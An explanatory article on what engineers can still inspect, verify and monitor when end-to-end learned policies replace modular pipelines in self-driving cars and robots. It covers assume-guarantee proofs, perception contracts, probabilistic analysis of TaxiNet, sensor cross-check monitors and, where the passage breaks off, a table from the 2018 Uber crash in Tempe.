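# What Can Still Be Inspected and Verified When End-to-End Learned Policies Control Robots and Cars

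## What changes when one learned policy replaces a robot's separate modules?

The software in a self-driving car or a robot arm turns sensor readings, such as camera images and distance measurements, into steering angles or motor torques many times a second. For about two decades engineers built this software as a *modular pipeline*, a chain of separate parts for localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control that pass each other defined quantities such as a map position or a list of nearby objects. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces the dominance of this design in driving back to the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles organised by the US defence research agency. In recent years many developers have replaced part or all of the chain with an *end-to-end policy*, a learned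 model trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or directly into motor commands.

Every hand-over between modules is an *inspection point*, where an engineer can read a quantity with a known meaning, test it, or set a limit on it. An end-to-end policy also has internal stages, but the numbers passed between them form a *hidden representation*, which training shapes without anyone assigning the numbers a meaning. How much of the engineer's access is lost varies considerably with the policy's design.

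### One scene through the modules

A car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) along a street of parked vehicles when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 22 metres ahead. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) sets out the usual order of modules, which would handle this scene roughly as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

Localisation matches the sensor readings against a stored map and outputs the car's position and heading. Perception outputs a list of objects with each one's class, position, size and velocity. One entry now describes a pedestrian 22 metres ahead, 2.5 metres to the right of the car's path and moving left at 1.4 metres per second. The outputs of the two modules make up the *state estimate*, the system's explicit record of where the car is, what is around it and how everything is moving.

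Prediction extends each entry a few seconds into the future. The pedestrian's predicted path enters the car's path after about 1.8 seconds, and at its present speed the car would reach that point after 2.2 seconds. To avoid a collision, planning produces a trajectory, a series of positions with a speed at each. Braking at 3 metres per second squared stops the car in 10²/(2 × 3), or about 17 metres, which leaves 5 metres to spare. Control converts the trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle.

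A robot arm that picks up a mug works in much the same way. One module uses a depth camera to estimate the mug's position and orientation as six numbers. A grasp planner chooses where the gripper should close, such as on the handle, and how wide it should open. A motion planner searches for a sequence of joint angles that gets the gripper there, and a collision checker tests each step against a geometric model of the table, the shelf and the arm itself. If a step would make the elbow hit the shelf, the software discards the path before any motor turns. A learned policy for the same job takes the camera image and outputs the next small movements of the arm. The policy may well encode the mug's position somewhere, but it has no separate module that outputs it.

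Modular systems can also use machine learning. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a modular architecture in which neural networks already handle much of perception and prediction, while the interfaces between modules stay fixed. According to the paper, as long as each module meets its specification, developers can assure the modules separately and update one without re-approving the whole system.

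### Why developers moved

Interfaces between modules lose information. Suppose the detector gives the half-hidden pedestrian a confidence score of 0.4, and the object list admits only entries above 0.5. The planner then receives a list without the pedestrian, although the camera image contained evidence of one. Wang and colleagues identify such thresholding and filtering as a common source of loss. Information is also lost about the objects that do make the list. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, points out that a detector typically outputs a bounding box and a class label, and drops the surrounding context that might have helped the decision.

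Errors also pass from one module to the next. A tracker needs several camera frames to measure a velocity. If it first reports the pedestrian's speed as zero, the prediction module forecasts that the person will stay beside the van, and the planner continues at 36 km/h, even though both modules are working as designed. Kapse gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a bad path plan. Separate training makes this worse, because developers tune each module to its own score. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that detection scores are only weakly related to planning. For example, a detector can improve its score on distant parked cars that don't affect what the vehicle should do next.

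Nebot and Berrio Perez describe engineers spending years on heuristic rules for rare situations that human drivers handle intuitively, with no end in sight because the possible situations are unlimited. Ullrich and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two scenes in which perception detects similar free space ahead. One is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane. The other is a street just after school ends, with the school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, where children may cross between the parked vehicles. An "if this, then that" rule for the street would have to account for the time of day and for public holidays.

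Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), gave the most detailed first-hand account of the change in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk for a workshop at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) that October. He said Tesla used to work with explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug". It gave them up partly because the interface between perception and planning was ill-defined and lossy, and partly because the company could not write down what people want from a driver. For example, braking too early for an obstacle is slow, braking too late is uncomfortable, and the right balance changes with speed.

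In one of Elluswamy's examples, a Tesla on a two-way road moves into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A rule that forbids using that lane would prevent this, and a rule that only penalizes it would require its designer to specify how much worse a head-on collision is than a splash. In another clip, the car waits for the last of several chickens to finish crossing, although it was in no danger of hitting one. In a third, the car backs up and drives around some geese standing still in the road. In a later post, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy called such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argued that a network learns the human answer from human driving data.

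A company picked these clips for a talk, so they show that the network can make such judgements but not how often it makes them badly. They also support less than Elluswamy concludes from them. If good behaviour around puddles is hard to code, that is a reason to *learn the planner* from human driving, but a learned planner can still take an object list as its input. PlanT, a research system included in the survey by Guan and colleagues, plans from object-level representations. The case for removing the object list rests on information loss, and Elluswamy has a better example of that. A car ahead spins out on a highway, and the Tesla brakes at roughly 4 metres per second squared before the other car has hit the barrier and bounced back into the lane. If an object list had recorded the spinning car only as a box with a sideways velocity, the spin could have passed for a lane change.

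There were also practical reasons to use a single network. Elluswamy said that it takes a predictable time to run, whereas branching code does not, and a moving car has to make decisions on time. Wang and colleagues observe that developers no longer have to pay people to label every object in the training data. A single network also avoids a growing number of modules. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the early industry practice of using one model for pedestrians, another for cars and another for green lights as "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale, although Waymo does not advocate pure end-to-end driving.

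### How much structure the learned designs keep

Guan and colleagues reasonably complain that "end-to-end" has become an overloaded term. The systems it covers range from those with almost nothing to inspect to those with nearly everything the old pipeline had.

The simplest design maps pixels to steering. ALVINN, which Kapse describes, did this in 1989 with a 30-by-32 camera image, an 8-by-32 image from a laser range finder, 29 hidden units and an output that gave the curvature of the turn. NVIDIA repeated the idea in 2016 with a much larger network. An engineer can read the image and the steering command, but nothing between them. A wheel angle at one instant does not show whether the car is about to stop for a pedestrian or pass in front of her. Later versions also take a route instruction such as "turn left", because the same junction can call for different actions, and an engineer can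 read that instruction too.

Tesla's system is near this end of the range but is far larger. Elluswamy said it takes in about two billion tokens (the units of data a network processes) for 30 seconds of driving and outputs two, the next steering and acceleration. The car no longer detects vehicles or road edges as an explicit step before acting, though engineers can prompt the same network to report them separately.

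Many end-to-end policies output a trajectory rather than direct control commands, and ordinary control software then follows it. The electric-car maker Rivian trains its driving model this way, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. This makes inspection easier because software can compare the planned path for the next few seconds with the road edge or another sensor's reading before the car follows it, although the reasons for the path still can't be inspected.

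Other developers keep the stages and train them together. In UniAD, a research system from 2023, detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning are recognisable parts of one network, and training uses errors in the plan to adjust all of them. An engineer can still read an object list and predicted paths, but how much these reveal about the plan depends on how the stages are connected. In their survey, Wang and colleagues sort these networks into sequential, parallel and mixed. In a sequential network, each stage feeds the next, so failing to detect a pedestrian directly affects the plan (although the stages often pass along learned vectors, and the readable boxes are a translation of those vectors). In a parallel network such as PARA-Drive, every task draws separately on one shared overhead representation of the scene. The object list could therefore include a pedestrian the plan doesn't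 account for, or the plan could account for a pedestrian missing from the list. Developers may also be tempted to remove stages, since some studies in the same survey find certain modules redundant for planning and drop them to save computation.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) starts from a model trained on images and text, and learns to output actions as well. A person can tell a robot to put a mug on the shelf, for example. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, an open model with about 10 billion parameters, applies a similar idea to driving. People can inspect both the instruction and the action. Some of these models also write out reasoning in plain language, which could give people something new to inspect if the text is related to how the model produced the action.

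Hybrid designs deliberately keep explicit quantities. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end that still outputs objects and road elements in structured form. NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz use what Nebot and Berrio Perez call a dual stack, in which an end-to-end policy drives while a conventional rule-based system runs beside it. An evaluator hands control to the rule-based system when confidence in the policy drops. The rule-based system keeps all the old inspection points, but it usually isn't driving.

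### What is on the road in late 2026

Systems at both ends of the range carry passengers. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as the companies building end-to-end systems. Tesla moved its driver-assistance product, Full Self-Driving (FSD), to a single network with version 12 in 2024. By December 2026, FSD had 1.7 million paying users and Tesla's robotaxis served eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 刘's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the company's shareholder meeting. Version 15 began to reach North American cars on 21 November. Its driving model now renders a live picture of the surroundings and the car's intended movement, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026).

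The British company Wayve began supervised rides with Uber in London in September (Wayve, 2026). The cars legally need a human in the driver's seat because they hold private-hire licences and the operators did not use Britain's new permit for driverless services (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Mercedes-Benz has also agreed to put Wayve's software into production cars within two years, according to Lambert (2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*).

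Waymo's hybrid has by far the longest driverless record of these systems. Waymo (2026) counts more than 270 million miles through the end of June. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the gap between the two companies is narrower than their public quarrel suggests, since both train a large model end to end. That is fair for training, but the systems still differ for inspection because Waymo's model has to produce the structured outputs, while Tesla's produces them on request.

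Robots are further behind than cars. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla trains the motor control of Optimus, its humanoid, end to end on the same principles as its cars, and that by 2025 Optimus was doing quality inspection and light assembly in Tesla's Fremont factory. NVIDIA's GR00T project aims to build a general policy that other makers can adapt to their own humanoids. Elon Musk does not expect a useful Optimus at scale until around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

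### How developers test and argue for these systems

*Open-loop testing* scores a policy on recorded data. The policy receives what the sensors recorded and proposes a path, and software measures how far that path lies from the one the human driver took. A common score is the average distance, (1/*T*) Σ ‖*p̂ₜ* − *pₜ*‖, where *pₜ* is the human's position at time step *t*, *p̂ₜ* is the proposed one and *T* is the number of steps. The test needs few resources and is repeatable, but it can mislead badly. Half a metre of error counts the same on either side of the human's path, even if a pedestrian is standing on one side. The recorded traffic also doesn't react to what the car does, which Waymo compares to stepping into a video replay.

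In *closed-loop testing*, in a simulator or on a road, the policy's actions change what happens next, so small mistakes can add up. A car that drifts slightly from where a human would have been meets views that are rare in its training data, makes another small error, and drifts further. This is a form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets. Elluswamy said that a policy's open-loop performance may look "amazing" without the car driving well, and he ranked evaluation as the hardest of Tesla's three main problems. Tesla uses a second network to generate the camera views that would follow from each action. In one demonstration, his team reran an old failure in which the car had passed too close to a pedestrian. Under the newer policy, the car began to move over as soon as the person emerged from behind a parked car. The reliability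 of this result depends on how accurate the generated video is.

Test results apply to an *operational design domain*, the roads, weather, speeds or workplaces for which a developer declares a system fit. Waymo opened in Austin inside a fixed boundary and widened it as it gathered local results. Developers then use the results in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nebot and Berrio Perez insist that the safety case for a product like FSD has to cover the supervising human as well as the software.

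In a modular pipeline, the safety argument can be split into claims about each module, which an engineer can challenge separately. One claim might be that the detector finds a pedestrian at 22 metres in daylight with a stated reliability, and another that the planner always leaves room to stop for anything on the detector's object list. A policy that maps pixels directly to steering has no object list for either claim to refer to, so the argument has to rest on how the whole car behaves, and companies disagree sharply over how much of such evidence is enough.

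## What could engineers prove and test when state and plan were explicit?

In a modular pipeline, engineers could check each module before the car drove. They gave the detector a numerical requirement, such as finding every pedestrian within 60 metres with a position error of at most 2 metres, and measured its performance on recordings in which people had marked the true positions. Then they showed, sometimes with a mathematical proof, that the planner and brakes would keep the car safe *if* the detector met its requirement.

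### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Each module has a contract with two parts, an assumption about what it receives and a guarantee about what it delivers. The notation ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩ means that module *M* delivers *G* whenever its inputs satisfy *A*. For a detector *P* and everything downstream of it *C* (the planner, the controller and the physics of the car), the argument runs:

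⟨*E*⟩ *P* ⟨*G*⟩ and ⟨*G*⟩ *C* ⟨*S*⟩, therefore ⟨*E*⟩ *P* with *C* ⟨*S*⟩

Here *E* stands for the operating conditions, such as daylight and dry roads, *G* for the detector's requirement, and *S* for the safety property, such as never hitting a pedestrian on the object list. The detector's guarantee must be at least as strict as the planner's assumption, but the two numbers can differ. For example, a detector accurate to 1 metre can feed a planner that tolerates errors of up to 2 metres.

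The car's movements complicate this guarantee because they determine what the camera sees next. If the team tested its detector only on images taken near the middle of the lane, the guarantee no longer holds once the car drifts, and a detection error may cause that drift. Engineers avoid circular reasoning by proving safety one time step at a time. They choose a set *R* of safe states and check that the car starts in it. They then prove that a car in *R* that receives a reading within the allowed error will still be in *R* one step later. With this proof, the detector has to meet its requirement only inside *R*.

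### Braking for a pedestrian

Suppose a car is doing 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a person standing in the road. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

*vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

where *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay and *a* the braking rate. The planner has only estimates of the speed and the distance. If the speed estimate can be off by 0.5 metres per second, the car may really be doing 15.5, and then it needs 7.75 + 20.02, or about 27.8 metres. If the range can be off by 2 metres, the pedestrian may be 2 metres closer than reported. The planner must therefore brake when the *reported* distance falls to about 29.8 metres.

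The proof is that whenever the reported distance is above 29.8 metres, the true distance is above 27.8, which is enough to stop in even at the higher speed. The 0.5 seconds has to include the gap between readings. The same formula gives the speed limit for a 60-metre detection range. A car whose true speed is 24 metres per second needs 12 + 48 = 60 metres to stop, so the planner may allow an estimated speed of up to 23.5 metres per second, or about 85 km/h. Formal rules for a safe distance extend this calculation to moving traffic.

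Each number in the sum belongs to a team that can test it independently of the other numbers. The last column shows how far away the planner would have to start braking if only that number got worse.

| Quantity | Team | How the team tests it | Trigger distance if it worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range error, 2 m | Perception | Recordings with marked positions | 30.8 m at an error of 3 m |
| Speed error, 0.5 m/s | Localisation | Comparison with a more precise instrument | 31.3 m at an error of 1 m/s |
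| Delay, 0.5 s | Computing platform | Timing under full load | 32.9 m at 0.7 s |
| Braking, 6 m/s² | Brakes and chassis | Track tests on the declared road surfaces | 39.8 m at 4 m/s² |
| Trigger distance, 29.8 m | Planning | Proof from the other four, then simulation | – |

If the perception team installs a new detector that still meets the 60-metre and 2-metre limits, it repeats its own tests and checks that the parts fit together, but the braking proof still holds. Ullrich and colleagues attribute this saving in work to fixed interfaces. If the new detector's error is 3 metres and nobody tells the planning team, the car starts to brake 1 metre too late and may hit the pedestrian at about 3.5 metres per second (12 km/h). A change in the weather can affect several teams at once. Rain lengthens the braking distance and blurs the camera image, so the perception team has to retest software it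 hasn't changed.

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) derives requirements of this kind for a car approaching a crossing. The researchers, from Bosch and the University of York, started from the rule that the car shall stop if a pedestrian is crossing. They estimated that a comfortable stop from 60 km/h takes about 50 metres, so the detector has to identify people on or near the crossing from that distance. It may miss a person in at most one frame out of five, and may misplace them by at most 50 centimetres. The paper doesn't fully explain the 50-metre figure, but a reviewer can find that gap only because the derivation is written down. At the assumed braking rate of 20 km/h per second, the car would stop in 25 metres, and the paper doesn't itemise the other 25, which amount to 1.5 seconds of travel.

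They then trained a detector on a public set of driving videos and checked it against the list. By a standard measure that averages over a range of false-alarm rates, it missed 29% of pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, and 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels, who tend to be furthest away. Most people in the videos were much closer than 50 metres. The imagined car was for British roads, but none of the crossings were British. The team also could not test the one-in-five limit. The detector fell far short of what was required, but the researchers could state which requirements it failed, which they couldn't assess and what data they would need.

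### TaxiNet and the aircraft that drifts off the line

Few vision networks always stay within a strict error bound, and when one exceeds it the braking proof no longer applies. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead uses probabilities to analyse an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

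No verification tool could handle the network, the camera and the weather together, so the researchers replaced all three with a table of errors. They divided the distance into five bands and the angle into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions, and counted its answers. In 7,035 of the images the aircraft was pointing straight ahead. TaxiNet reported "straight" for 67.5% of these, "left" for 30.4% and "right" for 2.1%. In general, the probability of reporting state *s′* when the true state is *s* is

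*α*(*s*, *s′*) = *C*(*s*, *s′*) / Σ *C*(*s*, ·)

where *C* counts the images and the sum runs over all possible reports. The team combined this table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion. The result was a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of each next state depend only on the present one. A program called PRISM then calculated the probability of leaving the permitted range within a given number of steps.

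A reader can trace a single failure by hand from the published tables. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight. With probability 0.842 × 0.304, or about 26%, TaxiNet estimates the position correctly but misclassifies the heading as left. The controller turns right, which moves the aircraft one band to the right and leaves its nose pointing right. On the next step, with probability 0.339 × 0.107, or about 4%, TaxiNet estimates that the aircraft is on the line and pointing left. The controller turns right again, and the aircraft's heading exceeds 35 degrees. PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such sequences over 30 steps in under a tenth of a second on a laptop. The network's size makes no difference because only its table of errors enters the model.

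The researchers also added a filter that rejects an image when certain neuron values inside TaxiNet point to a large error. About 82% of images passed. Heading accuracy was 76% among those images, up from 70% without the filter, and the calculated risk fell. The researchers also tried to calculate how far sampling error in the table could shift the results, but the calculation hit a two-hour limit beyond four steps.

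TaxiNet was much less accurate in the dark, which its overall accuracy figures hid. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) separated bright images from dark ones and found that TaxiNet judged the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. For an aircraft at least 90% likely to start on the line and pointing straight, they calculated a worst-case probability of failure over 40 steps of 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. Pooling all the images, as the earlier study had done, gives 0.307, which is about ten times the bright-light figure and little more than half the dark one.

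Watson and colleagues also applied assume-guarantee reasoning to successive stretches of a journey. Suppose that from any start satisfying a condition *φ*, a stretch ends in failure with probability at most *ε*, and that *φ* holds again at the end if the vehicle hasn't failed. Then the probability of a failure somewhere in *k* consecutive stretches is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)*ᵏ*. If *ε* is 1%, the bound for ten stretches is about 9.6%. The bound holds for bright and dark stretches in any order, provided each kind meets the same condition. In a second case, a simulated race car had a worst-case failure probability of 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. Watson and colleagues suggest a designer might accept the car for clockwise tracks and rework it for counterclockwise ones.

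### Perception contracts

Another line of work keeps strict bounds but derives them from what the controller can tolerate. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) note that it is hard to define a lane by pixel brightness but easy to define what it means for a car to stay in one. For each true position of the car, they analyse the steering program to find the largest set of perceived positions that still keeps the car safe. They then run the real perception network and count how often its output falls inside that set.

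Later papers call such a mapping from true states to permitted readings a *perception contract*. The version in Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), *Refining Perception Contracts*, has two conditions. In a slightly simplified form, with *h* for the perception system, *e* for the environment, *g* for the controller, *f* for the vehicle's motion and *M*(*x*) for the permitted readings in state *x*, they are:

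- **Conformance:** *h*(*x*, *e*) lies in *M*(*x*) for every state *x* in *R* and every environment *e* in the declared range.
- **Correctness:** *f*(*x*, *g*(*y*)) lies in *R* for every *x* in *R* and every reading *y* in *M*(*x*).

Together, the two conditions give the one-step proof described above. The 2-metre limit in the braking example is a very simple contract, with *M*(*d*) running from *d* − 2 to *d* + 2. A wider *M* is easier for the network to satisfy but harder for the controller to handle. Hsieh and colleagues tested a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of crops, both in simulation. The network's output matched the contract more than 90% of the time in some settings, such as a narrower range of environments, but poorly in other parts of the state space.

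Li and colleagues extended the method to a simulated aircraft landing by camera from 2,300 metres out and to a drone flying through gates. When no contract works for the full range of lighting, their algorithm narrows the range until it finds either a contract it can prove sufficient or a condition that breaks the system. It flagged a low sun as one such condition. An engineer could use the remaining range as part of the operational design domain and give a reason for each limit.

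Correctness can be proved, but conformance has to come from samples. If a fraction *p̂* of *n* independent test readings satisfies the contract, then with confidence 1 − *δ* the true fraction *p* is at least

*p̂* − √(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*))

For 99% confidence, this requires about 23,000 readings for a margin of one percentage point and 2.3 trillion for a margin of one in a million. A sharper formula for tests with no failures reduces the larger number to 4.6 million, but the readings must still be independent, and neighbouring video frames are not. Strictly, the bound also applies only to a contract chosen before the test. The algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so a careful engineer would repeat the count on new ones.

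On the road, only the reading is available, not the true state, so the contract has to work in reverse, from a reading to the states that could have produced it. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes a learned mapping from a reading to its possible error, which a controller can allow for. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, estimate the set of states that could have produced a reading and make the car act on the riskiest one. The braking example also does this by assuming a speed of 15.5 metres per second and a pedestrian 2 metres nearer.

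The tests used simulated cars following another vehicle, with three road shapes, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them deliberately severe. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations were safe. With standard neural networks detecting vehicles and lanes, 45 ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane. The correction made 33 of those safe and lengthened journeys by about 2.8%. In the other 12, the true state had at some point been outside the estimated set, so the proof's assumption was false. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The theorem held wherever its assumption did, but failures of that assumption left more than a quarter of the unsafe cases uncorrected.

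### Checking prediction and planning at Five

Prediction and planning are easier to verify than perception because their inputs are already positions and speeds. The British company Five, which ran self-driving trials in London, designed both to be checkable. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes a prediction method called GRIT, which estimates where another driver is heading using decision trees learned from recorded traffic. Each path through a tree lists conditions, such as being in the left lane and slowing down, and ends in the probability that a driver who meets them is heading for a particular goal.

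A tree like this translates directly into logic. An engineer can write down a property, for example that slowing in a turning lane should never make a turn less likely. A program called an SMT solver then either finds an input that violates the property or proves that none exists. In tests on four urban scenarios, GRIT was about as accurate as deep-learning methods. However, the proof covers only the tree, and the other driver may still do something the tree rated as unlikely.

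Five's planner has hard constraints, such as staying on the road and avoiding other vehicles, and preferences, such as a smooth ride. It first solves a simplified version of the problem, then uses the answer as the starting point for the full version. A solution to the full version obeys the hard constraints, given the predicted positions of other vehicles. The first stage was too slow for fast traffic, so Five trained a neural network to imitate the planner and kept the final optimisation to correct the network's output. Hawasly and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is lost if this optimisation doesn't finish in time.

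The company also tested the planner with error models. A small network learned to reproduce the mistakes of a laser-based detector, including missed vehicles, so that engineers could run many simulated drives without computing every laser reflection. They could do this only because the detector and its substitute both output a list of objects.

### Where verification by parts falls short

The braking proof needs a bound on the error, but developers usually measure the average. A detector that is 0.3 metres off in 99% of readings and 20 metres off in the rest has an average error of only 0.5 metres, yet it can cause a fatal collision. Probabilistic models such as the TaxiNet one handle this better because, as Watson and colleagues point out, a contract doesn't quantify the risk once perception has violated it. But the quality of these models' output depends on how the data are grouped, as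 the difference between 0.030 and 0.551 shows.

Errors also persist over time. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is 1 in 100,000. If each miss is followed by another 90% of the time, because the person is wearing a dark coat against a dark wall, the chance is 6.6%. The TaxiNet model draws a new error at every step, although a worn centre line or a dirty lens would still be there a moment later. Separating bright from dark conditions removes only one source of persistent error. Gauerhof and colleagues address the problem directly by allowing at most one missed frame in five, but this is the requirement they had no way to test. In operation, a monitor that compares the camera with another sensor can catch some of these runs of errors.

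A third weakness is that the proofs cover only what the state estimate contains. TaxiNet's model has two variables, so it can't represent a second aircraft on the taxiway. The braking proof covers pedestrians on the list but not a child hidden behind a van. One method tries to close part of this gap by inferring hidden objects from other people's driving. When a car slows down in a way that makes sense only if someone is crossing in front of it, the method raises its estimate that someone is there. This reduced collisions in simulation, but such additions help only with gaps that engineers have thought of.

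Contracts are also harder to write when modules depend on each other in both directions, and Ullrich and colleagues warn that modular assurance reaches its limits here. Suppose the prediction module forecasts that a driver will give way if the car pulls out, and the planner pulls out because of that forecast. Each module can meet its own specification even though nothing outside the two modules supports the decision. Making predictions that don't depend on the car's plan avoids this problem, but Ullrich and colleagues say it tends to make the car more passive.

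The last difficulty matters most for a fair comparison with end-to-end policies. The perception module in nearly all these cases was itself a neural network, and nobody can define "pedestrian" in pixels so that a solver can check the network against the definition. Păsăreanu and colleagues had to assume that the images in operation would follow the same distribution as the test images, and left relaxing that assumption to future research. Even in a modular pipeline, engineers could prove what the car would do given a certain perception error, but they could only measure the error itself on samples. Those measurements were useful because the network's output was a distance in metres, which testers could compare with the true distance and planners could use in a formula. End-to-end policies are just as exposed to unfamiliar images, and they often have no such output to sample.

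## What could explicit outputs reveal during operation and after a crash?

A modular car on the road has no marked positions to check its detector against, but it has several estimates of the same thing. A *runtime monitor*, a component that watches a system in operation, can compare these estimates and raise an alarm when they disagree. If the car also saves the estimates, investigators can use them after a crash to work out which part of the system failed.

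### Comparing modules while the car drives

Suppose the camera detector lists a pedestrian beside a parked van, but the lidar detector, which uses laser distance measurements, lists nothing there. If both sensors have a clear view, at least one detector is wrong, and software can establish this without knowing whether a pedestrian is there. Software can also compare detections with the stored map. If the map contains a traffic light at the next junction but the camera detector reports none, then the view is blocked, the detector has missed the light, or the map is out of date.

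Other checks need only one sensor. If a track shows a pedestrian moving 3 metres in a tenth of a second, the implied speed is 30 metres per second, so the tracker has probably confused two people. A monitor can also compare predictions with what happens next. If the prediction module forecast that a pedestrian would be 1.4 metres further left after one second and she is still at the kerb, the forecast was wrong, and the planner can give her more room.

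A failed comparison between two modules doesn't reveal which one is at fault. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, worked out when a set of such tests can. The researchers, from MIT, listed the ways each module and each output could fail, and drew a graph that links every test to the failures it might expose. The simplest useful case has three detectors and a test for each pair:

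| What is wrong | Camera–lidar test | Camera–radar test | Lidar–radar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar only | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Radar only | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and lidar miss the same object | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Each single fault produces a different pattern of results. But when the camera and lidar both miss a deer that the radar has detected, the results are the same as if the radar had falsely reported a deer.

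The researchers call a graph *κ*-diagnosable if the pattern always identifies the faults correctly when at most *κ* are present at once. The three-detector graph is 1-diagnosable. They took the general conditions from earlier work on computers whose processors test each other, which the group had already applied to robots in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020). For tests that compare two outputs and can miss a fault only when both are wrong, *κ* can't exceed either (*N* − 1)/2, where *N* is the number of possible failures in the graph, or the number of tests on the least-tested failure. Identifying any two simultaneous faults therefore requires a graph with at least five possible failures and at least two tests on each.

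Real tests also raise false alarms, so the team built a probabilistic version. Suppose a test detects a camera fault with probability 0.9 and gives a false alarm about the lidar with probability 0.02. If only the camera is faulty, the test passes with probability 0.1 × 0.98, or about 10%. The software learns these probabilities from examples, then searches for the set of faults that best explains all the test results.

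The team tried this in a simulator on Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They monitored the object lists from its camera, lidar and radar detectors and from the module that fuses the detectors' outputs. Eighteen tests compared these four lists in pairs for whether they had the same number of objects, and whether matched objects were within 2.5 metres of each other and had the same class. The ten scenarios included an overturned truck and two turkeys.

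The probabilistic method correctly classified 93.3% of the possible failures as present or absent. It did better on outputs (96.7%) than on the modules responsible for them (83.0%). These figures somewhat overstate its performance, because most failures are absent at any given moment and every correct "absent" counts. The method identified about 67% of the faults that did occur. A much simpler rule, which always attributes the fault to whichever sensor the designer trusts less, scored 92.4% overall. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed was a better way to detect only *whether* something was wrong. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the probabilistic method. Comparing each moment with the one before raised the share of reported output faults that were real from about 90% to 97% for the best method.

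The theoretical guarantee depends heavily on how good the tests are. The Apollo graph is 5-diagnosable if every test catches every fault it covers, and 3-diagnosable if a test can miss faults only when everything it covers has failed. If a test may pass despite any fault, the graph's diagnosability, *κ*, drops to zero. Tests of this last kind are the easiest to build, and the team assumed it was using them when it ran its own non-probabilistic method.

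In another scenario, which was not in the software's training data, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed about 1.4 seconds to stop at that speed. The deer then moved from the radar's field of view into the lidar's, and the lidar missed it too. Because the camera and lidar were wrong in the same way, every test passed and the alarm stopped for a few metres. Over ten runs in varied light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before impact, and there were no false alarms. Ten runs of one scene are little evidence about false alarms in ordinary traffic, where braking at every disagreement between detectors would be dangerous.

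A single network that takes in all the sensor data doesn't produce separate camera and lidar object lists to compare. Its developers can add detectors alongside it or try to read warning signs from its hidden representations.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber gave investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) a playback of what the software had recorded. They used it to reconstruct how the system had classified the woman and what path it had predicted for her.

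| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No change |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | No change |
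| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
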